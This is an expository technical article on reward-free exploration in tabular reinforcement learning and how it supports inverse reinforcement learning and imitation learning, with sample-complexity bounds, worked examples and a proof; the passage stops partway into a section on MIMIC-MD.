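# Reward-free exploration as a first stage for inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

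## What is reward-free exploration, and why would someone learning from an expert need it?

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries to find good behaviour by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Usually the environment also returns a reward, a number after each action, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. In reward-free exploration, the learner first acts without a reward and records only which states followed which actions. It is then given a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from those records alone. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) introduced the framework in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, partly because practitioners tend to redesign a reward many times before they get the behaviour they want, and rerunning the whole learning process for each version wastes data.

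Someone learning from an expert has much the same difficulty. A driver or a helicopter pilot can demonstrate good behaviour, but nobody has written down the reward behind it. The learner will have to consider many candidate rewards without knowing beforehand which ones.

### States, policies and values

The mathematical setting is an episodic Markov decision process without a reward. It has S states, A actions, a starting state, episodes of H steps, and a transition model P, where Pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the learner takes action a in state s at step h. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. The setting is tabular when S and A are small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every state and action. A reward function r completes the process. It assigns a number rₕ(s, a) to each state, action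 and step. Here that number lies between 0 and 1, though some papers allow values from −1 to 1.

A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state and step, the probability of each action. Its value V(π, r) is the average total reward it earns per episode, so it lies between 0 and H. Its visitation distribution dₕ(s, a | π) is the probability that a learner following π is in state s and takes action a at step h.

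*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes an agent choosing among paths that lead to different objects, some much harder to reach than others. This example uses two such paths, with invented numbers. At step 1, the walker stands at a fork and chooses the cliff path or the meadow path, earning a reward of 0.1 either way. The cliff path leads to a treasure with probability 0.1, and the meadow path leads to a carrot with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the walker ends up in a thicket. At step 2, the walker earns 1 for the treasure, 0.5 for the carrot, or nothing in the thicket.

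A walker who always takes the meadow path earns 0.6 in nine episodes out of ten and 0.1 in the remaining one, which averages 0.55. Counting visits gives the same figure. The walker takes the meadow path with probability 1, reaches the carrot with probability 0.9 and the thicket with probability 0.1, and 1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55. In general,

V(π, r) = Σ dₕ(s, a | π) · rₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over every step, state and action.

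Most of what follows uses this formula because it separates the environment from the reward. The transition model affects only the visitation probabilities, which are multiplied by a separate list of rewards. If the carrot turns out to be worth 0.05, the walker still reaches it as often as before, so we can recompute what each policy earns without walking either path again. The meadow policy now earns 0.145 and the cliff policy still earns 0.2, so the cliff policy is now the better choice.

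### What an expert's behaviour can and cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning, looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) estimates rewards along the way, but it guarantees only that the final policy performs close to the expert, and Abbeel and Ng note that it may never recover the true reward. Recovering the reward is useful for understanding the expert's motives or training a learner in a changed environment.

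An expert's behavior does not determine a unique reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has value zero, so any expert's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing one reward among the many that fit. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards remain however many trajectories the expert supplies. Recent theory mostly no longer tries to choose one. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) observe in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that finding one fitting reward is trivial, and ask instead for the whole feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

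Which rewards belong to that set depends on the transition model. Suppose the expert at the fork recommends the meadow path. Let c be the carrot's reward and t the treasure's, with the other rewards unchanged. With the true probabilities, the recommendation is optimal whenever 0.9c ≥ 0.1t, meaning the carrot is worth at least a ninth of the treasure. A learner who wrongly believes that both paths succeed nine times in ten would conclude from the same recommendation that c ≥ t. It would therefore rule out the true reward, under which the treasure is worth twice as much as the carrot. Watching the expert more closely would not correct this mistake. The learner has to find out how often the cliff path works, which requires someone to walk it unless the learner has a simulator.

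An apprentice can copy the expert's action in any state that appears in the demonstrations. In other states, it doesn't know what the expert would do or, because the transitions are unknown, which action leads back to states it has seen, so one mistake can spoil the rest of the episode. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that for a deterministic expert (one who always takes the same action in the same state and step), knowing the transition model reduces the worst-case error by a factor of at least √H. An apprentice can therefore also benefit from exploring, although unlike the reward learner, it can learn without it.

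### Many candidate rewards, one body of data

The classical algorithms sidestepped exploration by assuming that the learner could already plan. Abbeel and Ng's method is a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the optimal policy for that reward and add it to the collection.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when no reward leaves the expert ahead by more than ε.

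Each pass poses a new planning problem. In their grid-world experiments, where the plots run to thirty passes, Abbeel and Ng solved these problems with an exact planner that was given the transition probabilities. A learner without those probabilities has to run a reinforcement learning algorithm on every pass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that the learner must then solve the full exploration problem each time, which turns the fairly easy task of imitating someone into a hard task repeated many times. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still describes alternating between reward learning and policy optimisation as the traditional design, and sets out to replace it.

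The learner usually can't just reuse the data from its first pass if it collected them while pursuing a single reward. A walker chasing carrots soon stops trying the cliff path, so it records too few cliff episodes to judge a later candidate reward that puts nearly all the value on the treasure. Later candidates also depend on what earlier passes found, and an error estimate that is valid for a reward fixed in advance can fail for one chosen after looking at the data.

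Reward-free exploration deals with both problems. The learner estimates a transition model P̂ from its records. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every reward function at once, the policy that is optimal in P̂ must have a true value within ε of the best possible. Because δ covers all rewards together, the learner can try thousands of candidate rewards, choosing each based on the last, without increasing the probability of failure.

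Learning from an expert requires a slightly stronger property than this, because the learner must also evaluate policies that are not optimal for the current reward. This property, called uniform policy evaluation, means that with probability at least 1 − δ, P̂ predicts the value of every policy under every bounded reward to within ε. According to *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), reward-free exploration methods usually have this property by design.

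In the first stage, the learner explores without a reward and estimates the transition model. In the second, it uses that model to infer the rewards that explain the expert's behavior or to compute a policy that imitates the expert. It does not go back to the environment to explore further, because the same model works for every reward and policy it might consider.

Xu and colleagues use the scheme to imitate an expert, and Zhao and colleagues use it to infer rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of such results, describes reward-free exploration as an upfront investment in coverage. The difficulty is that, in the tabular worst case, it takes about S times as many episodes as learning for a single known reward.

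### Two budgets, and three ways to consult an expert

A learner with access to an expert can use two sources of data. Expert sample complexity is the number of expert trajectories the learner needs, where a trajectory records the states and actions of one episode. Interaction complexity is the number of episodes the learner must run itself. One kind of data is usually harder or riskier to collect than the other. A surgeon's time is expensive while a simulated episode costs almost nothing, but with a real helicopter, one bad episode run by the learner may destroy the machine. An algorithm that reduces one complexity by increasing the other may therefore be better or worse depending on the task, and a bound on only one of them is not enough to tell.

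Access to the expert also varies. In the simplest case, the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories and cannot query the expert further, as in Abbeel and Ng's work and that of Xu and colleagues. The data then cover only states the expert reached.

Lindner and colleagues let the learner ask what the expert would do in the states it visits while exploring, as do Zhao and colleagues. This helps with reward inference because the learner can ask about states the expert would never reach. But in Lindner and colleagues' method, every exploration episode also uses up expert answers, so it requires more than an episode of exploration without queries. For imitation, the extra access helps surprisingly little. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, an apprentice who can query the expert at visited states does no better than one who copies a fixed set of demonstrations of the same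 size.

The learner has the most access when it has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) assume one in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and also let the learner query the expert in any state. This learner has no exploration problem because it can ask about the top of the cliff without climbing, whereas a walker who starts at the fork may need ten attempts to see the treasure once.

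### How to read a sample complexity bound

Results in this field guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's output is within ε of the target once it has collected a stated number of samples, called the sample complexity. The guarantee covers only the final output, not how well the learner performs while it explores. Whether ε is small depends on the episode length H, because values can be as high as H. An error of 1 is severe when an episode has two steps but slight when it has a thousand.

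An upper bound says that some particular algorithm succeeds with so many samples on every problem of the given size. A lower bound says that no algorithm can succeed with fewer on all of them. The symbol Ω marks a lower bound and leaves out constant factors. The symbol Õ marks an upper bound and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For estimating the feasible reward set with a generative model, Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound of

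Ω( (H³SA / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)) ),

and showed that sampling every state and action equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error ε therefore quadruples the samples. When S is the larger term in the last bracket, doubling the number of states nearly quadruples them too. Extra confidence is cheap: moving δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the logarithm.

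These expressions show how the number of samples grows, but they are poor predictions of the actual number needed. The omitted constants can be large. Papers also tend to drop lower-order terms, and the headline bound of Jin and colleagues omits one. These terms matter less as ε shrinks but may dominate at the accuracy needed in practice. The units also differ, since a call to a generative model yields one transition, while an episode contains H transitions.

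The last tool is the reduction, which solves one problem by translating it into another that already has a solution. Zhao and colleagues describe their online algorithm as building on a simple reduction to reward-free exploration, and the two-stage method as a whole has this form. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) formally sets out how reductions carry sample complexity bounds from one problem to the other. If learning from an expert reduces to reward-free exploration, any improvement in exploration algorithms also improves the bound for learning from an expert. But a proof that reward-free exploration needs many samples does not show that learning from one particular expert does too, because reward-free exploration prepares the learner for every possible reward.

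## How does reward-free exploration collect data that serve every reward?

A learner without a reward still has to choose actions, and choosing them at random can fail badly. In a corridor where one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start, a learner that chooses at random reaches the far end in about one in a million twenty-step episodes. Jin and colleagues avoid this by inventing rewards for the learner to pursue while it explores. Each is given for reaching one particular state, and together they lead the learner into every part of the environment that could matter.

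### Which states can the learner ignore?

The learner can't estimate transitions accurately everywhere, because some states are too hard to reach. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with five states, s₀ to s₄. Every episode starts in s₀, where the learner chooses between two actions, and it then stays in whichever state it reaches next. States s₁ and s₃ are easier to reach than s₂, for which the best chance is one in a million. No action leads to s₄.

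Ten visits to s₂ would take about ten million episodes, and those episodes would be wasted. A policy reaches s₂ with probability at most one in a million, and even if it then received the maximum reward at every remaining step, the total would be at most H. So s₂ cannot change the value of any policy by more than H/1,000,000, and s₄ cannot change it at all.

A state is significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least σ, a fixed threshold. (Jin and colleagues write δ for this threshold, but here δ is the allowed probability of failure.) With σ = 10⁻⁵, s₁ and s₃ are significant and s₂ is not.

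The threshold σ has to be low enough that ignoring all the states below it adds little error in total. The learner ignores at most S states at each step. A policy reaches each one with probability below σ, and a mistake about what follows adds an error of at most H. Over H steps the total error is at most H²Sσ, so setting σ = ε/(2SH²) keeps it below ε/2. With ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the learner can ignore any state it could reach in fewer than one in 20,000 episodes.

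### One invented reward for every state and step

The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Pick a state s and a step h, and invent a reward that pays 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise.
2. Run EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward for N₀ episodes, and keep all N₀ policies that it used.
3. Change each of these policies so that it chooses an action uniformly at random in s at step h.
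4. Repeat for every state and step, which gives a collection of SHN₀ policies.
5. Run N more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the collection, and record the transitions.

Under the invented reward, a policy's value is simply its probability of reaching s at step h. Let λ be the highest such probability that any policy achieves. Jin and colleagues chose EULER because its error shrinks when the best achievable value is small. Up to constants and logarithms, the average of its N₀ policies falls short of λ by at most

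√(SAHλ/N₀) + S²AH⁴/N₀.

This drops below λ/2 once N₀ is of order S²AH⁴/λ. Without the λ under the square root, N₀ would have to grow as 1/λ² instead of 1/λ, which is much worse for significant states that are hard to reach.

It follows that the recorded data cover every significant state. The policies trained to reach s succeed with probability at least λ/2 on average. They then take each of the A actions equally often, so they reach s and take a given action a with probability at least λ/(2A). The last stage draws from this batch of policies in one episode out of SH. If μₕ(s, a) is the probability that a recorded episode visits s and takes a at step h, then μₕ(s, a) is at least λ/(2SAH). No policy can visit s more often than λ, so for every policy π and every significant state,

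dₕ(s, a | π) / μₕ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH.

The fork with the cliff and meadow paths has four states, two actions and two steps, so the ratio is at most 32. The policy that reaches the treasure most often does so in one episode out of ten, so the data contain each action at the treasure in at least one episode out of 320.

Jin and colleagues also derived guarantees for older exploration methods. For a version of RMAX that rewards the learner only for entering unfamiliar states, their bound grows as H¹¹S²A/ε³ and in proportion to 1/δ rather than log(1/δ). For a method that seeks the policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible, their analysis gives a bound that grows as S⁵, though they do not rule out a better analysis.

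### From coverage to accurate values

The learner estimates P̂ by counting how often each next state followed each state and action. Take any policy π and reward r, and let V̂(π, r) be the value that P̂ predicts. The prediction is wrong only because P̂ sends the learner to the wrong next states with slightly the wrong probabilities, and a standard identity adds up these mistakes:

V̂(π, r) − V(π, r) = Σ dₕ(s, a | π) · Σ [P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) − Pₕ(s′ | s, a)] · V̂ₕ₊₁(s′).

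The outer sum runs over steps, states and actions, and the inner sum over next states s′. V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) is the reward that π would still collect from s′ onward according to P̂.

Insignificant states contribute at most ε/2 to this difference. For the other states, Jin and colleagues bound the inner sum, which is the error at one state and action. They show that the average square of this error over the recorded data is at most of order H²S/N, for all policies and rewards at once. A policy visits each of these states and takes a given action there at most 2SAH times as often as the data do, so the average squared error under the policy is at most of order S²AH³/N. Taking the square root and summing over H steps gives a total error of order √(S²AH⁵/N), which falls below ε/2 when N is of order H⁵S²A/ε².

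That count leaves out the episodes used to find the policies. With σ = ε/(2SH²), each of the SH invented rewards needs about S³AH⁶/ε episodes, which adds about S⁴AH⁷/ε in total. The headline bound omits this lower-order term, which is smaller than the main term only when ε is below about 1/(S²H²). With ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, it is about a thousand times larger than the main term, ignoring constants and logarithms.

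### Choosing well and predicting well

Jin and colleagues prove uniform policy evaluation as an intermediate step. Their definition of success requires only a planning guarantee, meaning a near-optimal policy for whichever reward is later given.

Uniform policy evaluation implies the planning guarantee. Let π\* be the true optimal policy for r and π̂ the optimal policy for r in P̂. Suppose every policy's predicted value is within ε/2 of its true value. Then the predicted value of π\* is at most ε/2 below its true value. The predicted value of π̂ is at least as high as that of π\*, since π̂ is optimal in P̂, and the true value of π̂ is at most ε/2 below its predicted value. So π̂ is within ε of optimal.

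A learner can meet the planning guarantee without being able to predict how much reward it will collect. If every state has only one action, every policy is optimal for every reward, so the planning guarantee holds without any data. Predicting how much reward the learner will collect still requires knowing where that action leads.

Uniform policy evaluation also extends to the randomised policies and negative rewards that arise with experts. A policy that randomises between actions is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at the start of the episode, with the same probabilities in P̂ as in the true environment. A bound that holds for all deterministic policies therefore holds for randomised ones too. If rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the error at most doubles.

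### Exploring where the model is least certain

Jin and colleagues' algorithm fixes its number of episodes in advance and discards the transitions it sees while searching for policies. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced the separate searches with one continuous run that uses every episode. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps an upper bound E on how wrong its value predictions could be, and recomputes it after each episode, working backwards from the last step:

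Eₕ(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)·√(2β/n) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max Eₕ₊₁(s′, b) }.

Here n counts how often the learner has taken a in s at step h, the maximum is over the next action b, and β is roughly S + log(1/δ), up to logarithms. The square-root term measures uncertainty about where a leads, and the sum adds the uncertainty the learner expects to meet later in the episode. In each episode, the learner takes the action with the largest E in every state, so a walker who has taken the meadow path fifty times and the cliff path twice will go back to the cliff. The learner stops exploring when the largest E at the starting state is at most ε/2.

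With high probability, E bounds the prediction error for every reward and policy, even though neither appears in its formula. The error at step h has two sources. P̂ may give the wrong probabilities for the next state, which can change the prediction by at most the H − h reward still to come, and the predictions from the next state onward may also be wrong. The square-root term bounds the error from the wrong probabilities. Since E is zero after the last step, backward induction shows that it bounds the total error. RF-UCRL therefore has uniform policy evaluation to within ε/2 when it stops.

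It must also stop reasonably soon. As long as it continues, the bound at the starting state exceeds ε/2, so the policy it follows must be visiting states and actions with large uncertainty. But each visit raises n and shrinks that uncertainty. Over T episodes, the accumulated uncertainty is at most of order H²√(SATβ), while continuing requires it to be at least of order Tε. These two conditions are compatible only while T is below about H⁴SAβ/ε². The number of episodes is therefore at most

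Õ( (H⁴SA / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)) ),

a factor of H better than Jin and colleagues' main term, and without the extra S⁴AH⁷/ε.

RF-UCRL is close to an algorithm that Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proposed in 1994 for finding the best policy under a single reward. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that nearly the same procedure works for all rewards and gave a sharper analysis.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states. Each episode started in the middle and lasted 20 steps, and each move had a one-in-ten chance of going the wrong way. A random policy never reached the ends of the chain. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and its estimate of the best achievable value was nearly as accurate as that of a learner with a generative model. A related algorithm that was given the reward, which lay at the right-hand end, did better still. They left Jin and colleagues' algorithm out of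 the comparison because its theory gives N₀ and N only up to unspecified constants.

Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, removed another factor of H with an algorithm called RF-Express. The analysis of RF-UCRL allows for the future reward to vary over its whole range at every step, depending on the next state. This cannot happen at every step of the same episode. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance, which is the sum of the variances from the individual steps, is at most H². Counting the full variation at each step would give H³ instead.

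A learner who knows the reward can estimate these variances and use them to guide exploration. Without a reward it cannot, so Ménard and colleagues split the error into two factors. Apart from smaller terms, the prediction error for a policy is at most of order

√(sum of the step variances) × √(sum of β/n) ≤ H × √(sum of β/n),

where both sums weight each state and action by how often the policy visits it. The variances depend on the reward, but their sum never exceeds H². The other sum contains no reward at all, so the learner can explore to reduce it.

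RF-Express therefore uses an exploration bonus proportional to 1/n, whereas RF-UCRL and most earlier methods use 1/√n. After a hundred visits, a 1/√n bonus has fallen to a tenth of its initial size, while a 1/n bonus has fallen to a hundredth. The learner turns to less familiar states and actions sooner. RF-Express also stops with uniform policy evaluation to within ε/2, after at most

Õ( (H³SA / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)) )

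episodes. The constant in the proof is more than two million, multiplied by the square of a logarithm. The stopping rules of RF-UCRL and RF-Express depend on the data, and either algorithm can stop earlier in an easy environment, for instance one where the learner can reach only a few of the S states. These worst-case bounds do not measure that saving.

### Why all rewards cost S times as much as one

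For a single known reward, Ménard and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes when ε is small. The number for all rewards has S + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ), because the learner must know more accurately what happens after a single action.

Suppose an action leads to 100 next states with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. The expected count for each next state is 100, but the actual counts are typically off by about 8. Suppose also that a value function chosen before the data came in gives 50 of the states a value of 1 and the others 0. Some of the 50 have counts that are too high and some too low, so the errors mostly cancel, and the predicted average value is typically off by about 0.005.

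A value function chosen after the counts are known can assign 1 to exactly those states whose counts came out too high, so the errors don't cancel. The surplus is about 400 visits out of 10,000, which puts the prediction off by 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take about sixty times as many samples.

In general, n samples are enough to estimate the average of one fixed value function to within about H·√(log(1/δ)/n). If the estimates must be accurate for all value functions at once, the error grows to about H·√((S + log(1/δ))/n), so reaching the same accuracy takes roughly S times as many samples.

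A learner with one known reward mostly needs a bound for a fixed value function, because the optimal value function depends only on the reward and the true transition model, neither of which changes with the data. The error bound for Ménard and colleagues' algorithm for this problem still contains S, but only in a term that shrinks like 1/n and so matters little once ε is small. A learner that must be ready for every reward has to allow for a reward that happens to fit the errors in its own data. The additional log(1/δ) rarely changes this comparison. With 100 states, it would equal S only if δ, the allowed probability of failure, were about 10⁻⁴³.

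### Could a better algorithm avoid the extra S?

Jin and colleagues proved a worst-case lower bound on the number of episodes that any reward-free algorithm needs. Their proof starts with a single state, where each of A actions leads to one of 2n end states. Each action reaches all the end states with nearly equal probability, but is slightly more likely to reach some than others. A reward function can reward any subset of the end states, and the best action is the one most likely to reach that subset. To choose well for every reward, the learner must find out which end states each action is more likely to reach, which takes on the order of nA/ε² episodes.

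They then place n copies of this problem near the bottom of a branching tree that the learner can navigate at will. The copies share the same end states. A reward can pay 1 for arriving at one particular copy, which forces any good policy to go there and choose well. The learner must therefore solve all n copies, but each episode visits only one. With n proportional to S, that takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes. Because the end states can go on paying for the rest of the episode, the bound rises to

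Ω( S²AH² / ε² ).

The lower bound holds even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. RF-Express allows them to change from step to step, so the learner may have to estimate H different sets of probabilities. Ménard and colleagues suspected that this explained the remaining factor of H between their upper bound and the lower bound.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, proved that it does. Combining earlier results had given a lower bound of order (H³SA/ε²)·(S/H + log(1/δ)). They raised it to

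Ω( (H³SA / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)) ),

which RF-Express matches up to logarithmic factors. They obtained it as a by-product of a lower bound for inverse reinforcement learning. The expression is the same as in the generative-model bound of Metelli and colleagues, which counts single transitions rather than episodes.

Since uniform policy evaluation implies the planning guarantee, these lower bounds also apply to evaluation, up to constants. RF-Express provides both properties at the best possible rate, so in the worst case, getting accurate predictions as well as good plans requires essentially no more data than getting good plans alone.

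### Rewards fixed in advance, and later improvements

The lower bounds apply when the learner must be able to handle any reward. If it needs to handle only a limited list of rewards, chosen independently of the data, the extra factor of S disappears, even if the learner doesn't see the list while exploring. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward-agnostic exploration. Their algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² episodes when ε is small enough and the number of rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H. This is essentially the number needed to learn for one reward known from the start.

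Their algorithm first estimates how often different policies visit each state, working forward one step at a time. It then looks for a mixture of policies that maximizes the sum of log(dₕ(s, a) + c) over all steps, states and actions, where c is a small constant. The logarithm discourages mixtures that rarely visit some states and actions, because for visit probabilities well above c, going from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the sum about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.25. The learner runs the chosen mixture to collect its main data. Once it receives the rewards, it plans pessimistically, assuming low values where the data are sparse.

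With about H³S²A/ε² episodes, the same algorithm works for every reward, including rewards chosen after seeing the data. But Li and colleagues prove a guarantee only for planning, and pessimistic planning deliberately underestimates values instead of predicting them. The version for a fixed list of rewards, which needs fewer episodes, can't provide uniform policy evaluation in general either. If it did, it would also work for every reward, and the lower bound shows that H³SA/ε² episodes are too few for that.

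| Method | Episodes, main term without logarithmic factors | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² | Planning and uniform policy evaluation |
| RF-UCRL | H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | Planning and uniform policy evaluation |
| RF-Express | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | Planning and uniform policy evaluation |
| Li and colleagues, every reward | H³S²A/ε² | Planning |
| Li and colleagues, fixed list | H³SA/ε² | Planning for the listed rewards |

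Recent work has not changed the main terms. A comparison in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives S²AH³/ε² for reward-free exploration. The lower bound allows only logarithmic improvements in the worst case, so progress has to come from the lower-order terms. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) keeps the main terms of Li and colleagues but reduces the lower-order one. Its algorithm replaces many separate learning runs with a single run over a sequence of constructed rewards, using the samples already collected to help learn each new reward. For environments whose transition probabilities do not change from step to step, the paper reports an earlier upper bound of order H²S²A/ε², which matches Jin and colleagues' original lower bound.

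## How does an apprentice turn the explored data into a policy as good as the expert's?

After exploring, the learner has a transition model P̂ that predicts the value of every policy under every bounded reward. An apprentice isn't told the expert's reward, but it can instead try to match the expert's visitation distribution. A policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does will earn the same return as the expert, whatever the reward.

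Xu and colleagues build a general recipe on this idea:

1. Explore without a reward and estimate the transition model P̂.
2. Estimate the expert's visitation distribution from its demonstrations.
3. Find the policy whose visitation distribution in P̂ comes closest to that estimate.

The procedure is called a meta-algorithm because any suitable method can carry out each step. The learner explores without using the demonstrations. In the last step, it uses the estimated transition model P̂ to calculate how often any given policy would visit each state-action pair.

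### Measuring the distance between two policies' visits

"Closest" refers to the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between two visitation distributions:

‖d − d′‖ = Σ |dₕ(s, a) − d′ₕ(s, a)|,

where the sum runs over every step, state and action. The distance is 0 when two policies visit everything equally often, and it is at most 2 per step, or 2H in total.

In the fork example, an expert who always chooses the meadow path and an apprentice who chooses it nine times out of ten differ by 0.2 at step 1. At step 2, the apprentice reaches the carrot in 81% of episodes instead of 90%, the treasure in 1% instead of 0%, and the thicket in 18% instead of 10%. These differences add 0.18, for a total distance of 0.38. With the original rewards, the expert earns 0.55 and the apprentice 0.515, a gap of 0.035. The gap cannot exceed the distance when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the value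 formula multiplies each difference in visits by a number no larger than 1.

### Proof that the matched policy does as well as the expert

Let πᴱ be the expert's policy and π̄ the policy that the learner ends up with. Write d(π) for the true visitation distribution of a policy π, d̂(π) for its visitation distribution in P̂, and d̃ for the learner's estimate of d(πᴱ). Each step of the recipe has its own error:

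- Exploration: with probability at least 1 − δ_RFE, P̂ predicts the value of every policy to within ε_RFE, for every reward between −1 and 1.
- Estimation: with probability at least 1 − δ_EST, the distance ‖d̃ − d(πᴱ)‖ is at most ε_EST.
- Optimisation: ‖d̃ − d̂(π̄)‖ exceeds the smallest distance that any policy achieves by at most ε_OPT.

Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ_EST − δ_RFE, the imitation gap V(πᴱ, r) − V(π̄, r) is then at most

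2ε_EST + 2ε_RFE + ε_OPT.

The proof first needs to turn a guarantee about values into one about visits. Fix a policy π and consider a reward w that pays 1 wherever P̂ overstates the policy's visits and −1 wherever it understates them. Under this reward, every error in P̂ counts with a positive sign, so

V̂(π, w) − V(π, w) = Σ wₕ(s, a) · [d̂ₕ(s, a | π) − dₕ(s, a | π)] = ‖d̂(π) − d(π)‖.

The left side is at most ε_RFE, because uniform policy evaluation holds for every reward. So P̂ also predicts the visits of every policy to within ε_RFE. The learner cannot compute w, because w depends on the true transition model, but the guarantee still covers it.

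The rest of the proof, which appears in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions (Supplementary Material)*, applies the triangle inequality three times. It starts by replacing the true value of π̄ with its value in the model:

|V(πᴱ, r) − V(π̄, r)| ≤ |V(πᴱ, r) − V̂(π̄, r)| + |V̂(π̄, r) − V(π̄, r)| ≤ ‖d(πᴱ) − d̂(π̄)‖ + ε_RFE.

It then puts the estimate d̃ between the expert and the apprentice:

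‖d(πᴱ) − d̂(π̄)‖ ≤ ‖d(πᴱ) − d̃‖ + ‖d̃ − d̂(π̄)‖ ≤ ε_EST + ‖d̃ − d̂(π̄)‖.

Only the distance between d̃ and the apprentice's visits in the model remains. The learner chose π̄ to make this distance nearly as small as possible. The expert's own policy was one of the candidates, so π̄ matches d̃ at least as well as πᴱ does, up to ε_OPT:

‖d̃ − d̂(π̄)‖ ≤ ‖d̃ − d̂(πᴱ)‖ + ε_OPT ≤ ‖d̃ − d(πᴱ)‖ + ‖d(πᴱ) − d̂(πᴱ)‖ + ε_OPT ≤ ε_EST + ε_RFE + ε_OPT.

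Adding the three lines gives the bound.

For this argument, the learner doesn't need to know πᴱ, only that it is among the policies it searches. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either. But the bound holds in both directions, so an apprentice that matches a mediocre expert will perform only about as well as that expert.

### Why good planning is not enough

The proof requires P̂ to predict the visits of the policies π̄ and πᴱ, neither of which has to be optimal for any reward the learner has considered. The planning guarantee covers only policies that are optimal in P̂, so a model can satisfy it perfectly and still give an apprentice wrong predictions for π̄ and πᴱ.

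Suppose a walker takes either a left or a right path, arrives in an orchard or a thicket, and stays there for three more steps without making any further choices. The left path leads to the orchard with probability 0.5 and the right path with probability 0.1. A faulty model puts these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.5. Both are too high by 0.4, so the difference between them is still correct. A planner needs only this difference to compare the paths, so it chooses correctly for every reward.

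Suppose an expert takes the left path, so half of its demonstrations end in the orchard. In the faulty model, the left path reaches the orchard too often, which adds 0.8 to the distance at each of the three later steps, or 2.4 in total. The right path differs from the expert's choice at the fork, which adds 2, but in the model it then matches the expert's visits to the orchard exactly. The apprentice therefore takes the right path, since its distance is smaller and no mixture of the two paths does better. If each step in the orchard gives a reward of 1, the expert averages 1.5 per episode and the apprentice 0.3.

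An exploration method with only a planning guarantee, such as that of Li and colleagues, therefore needs a further proof before it can serve as the first step of this procedure.

### Estimating the expert's visits by counting

The obvious way to estimate the expert's visits is to count what fraction of the demonstrations pass through each state and action at each step. With m demonstrations, the fraction for a state that the expert visits with probability d is typically off by about √(d/m). A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so at most S of these errors arise at each step. Their sum is largest when all S states are equally likely, and it then comes to about √(S/m). Over H steps, the total is about H√(S/m), and keeping it below ε takes about

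H²S / ε²

expert trajectories.

A better analysis of counting would not remove this limitation in the worst case. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) constructed problems in which a policy that matches the counted visits falls short of the expert by about H√(S/m), even though the learner knows the transition model. In these problems, the learner stays in whichever state it starts in, so nothing later in an episode helps it correct an earlier error.

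### Copy the expert where possible and count the rest

Rajaraman and colleagues found a better estimate for the case where the learner knows the transitions and the expert is deterministic. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD ("MD" stands for "minimum distance"), uses the fact that a single visit to a state shows what such an expert always does there at that step.

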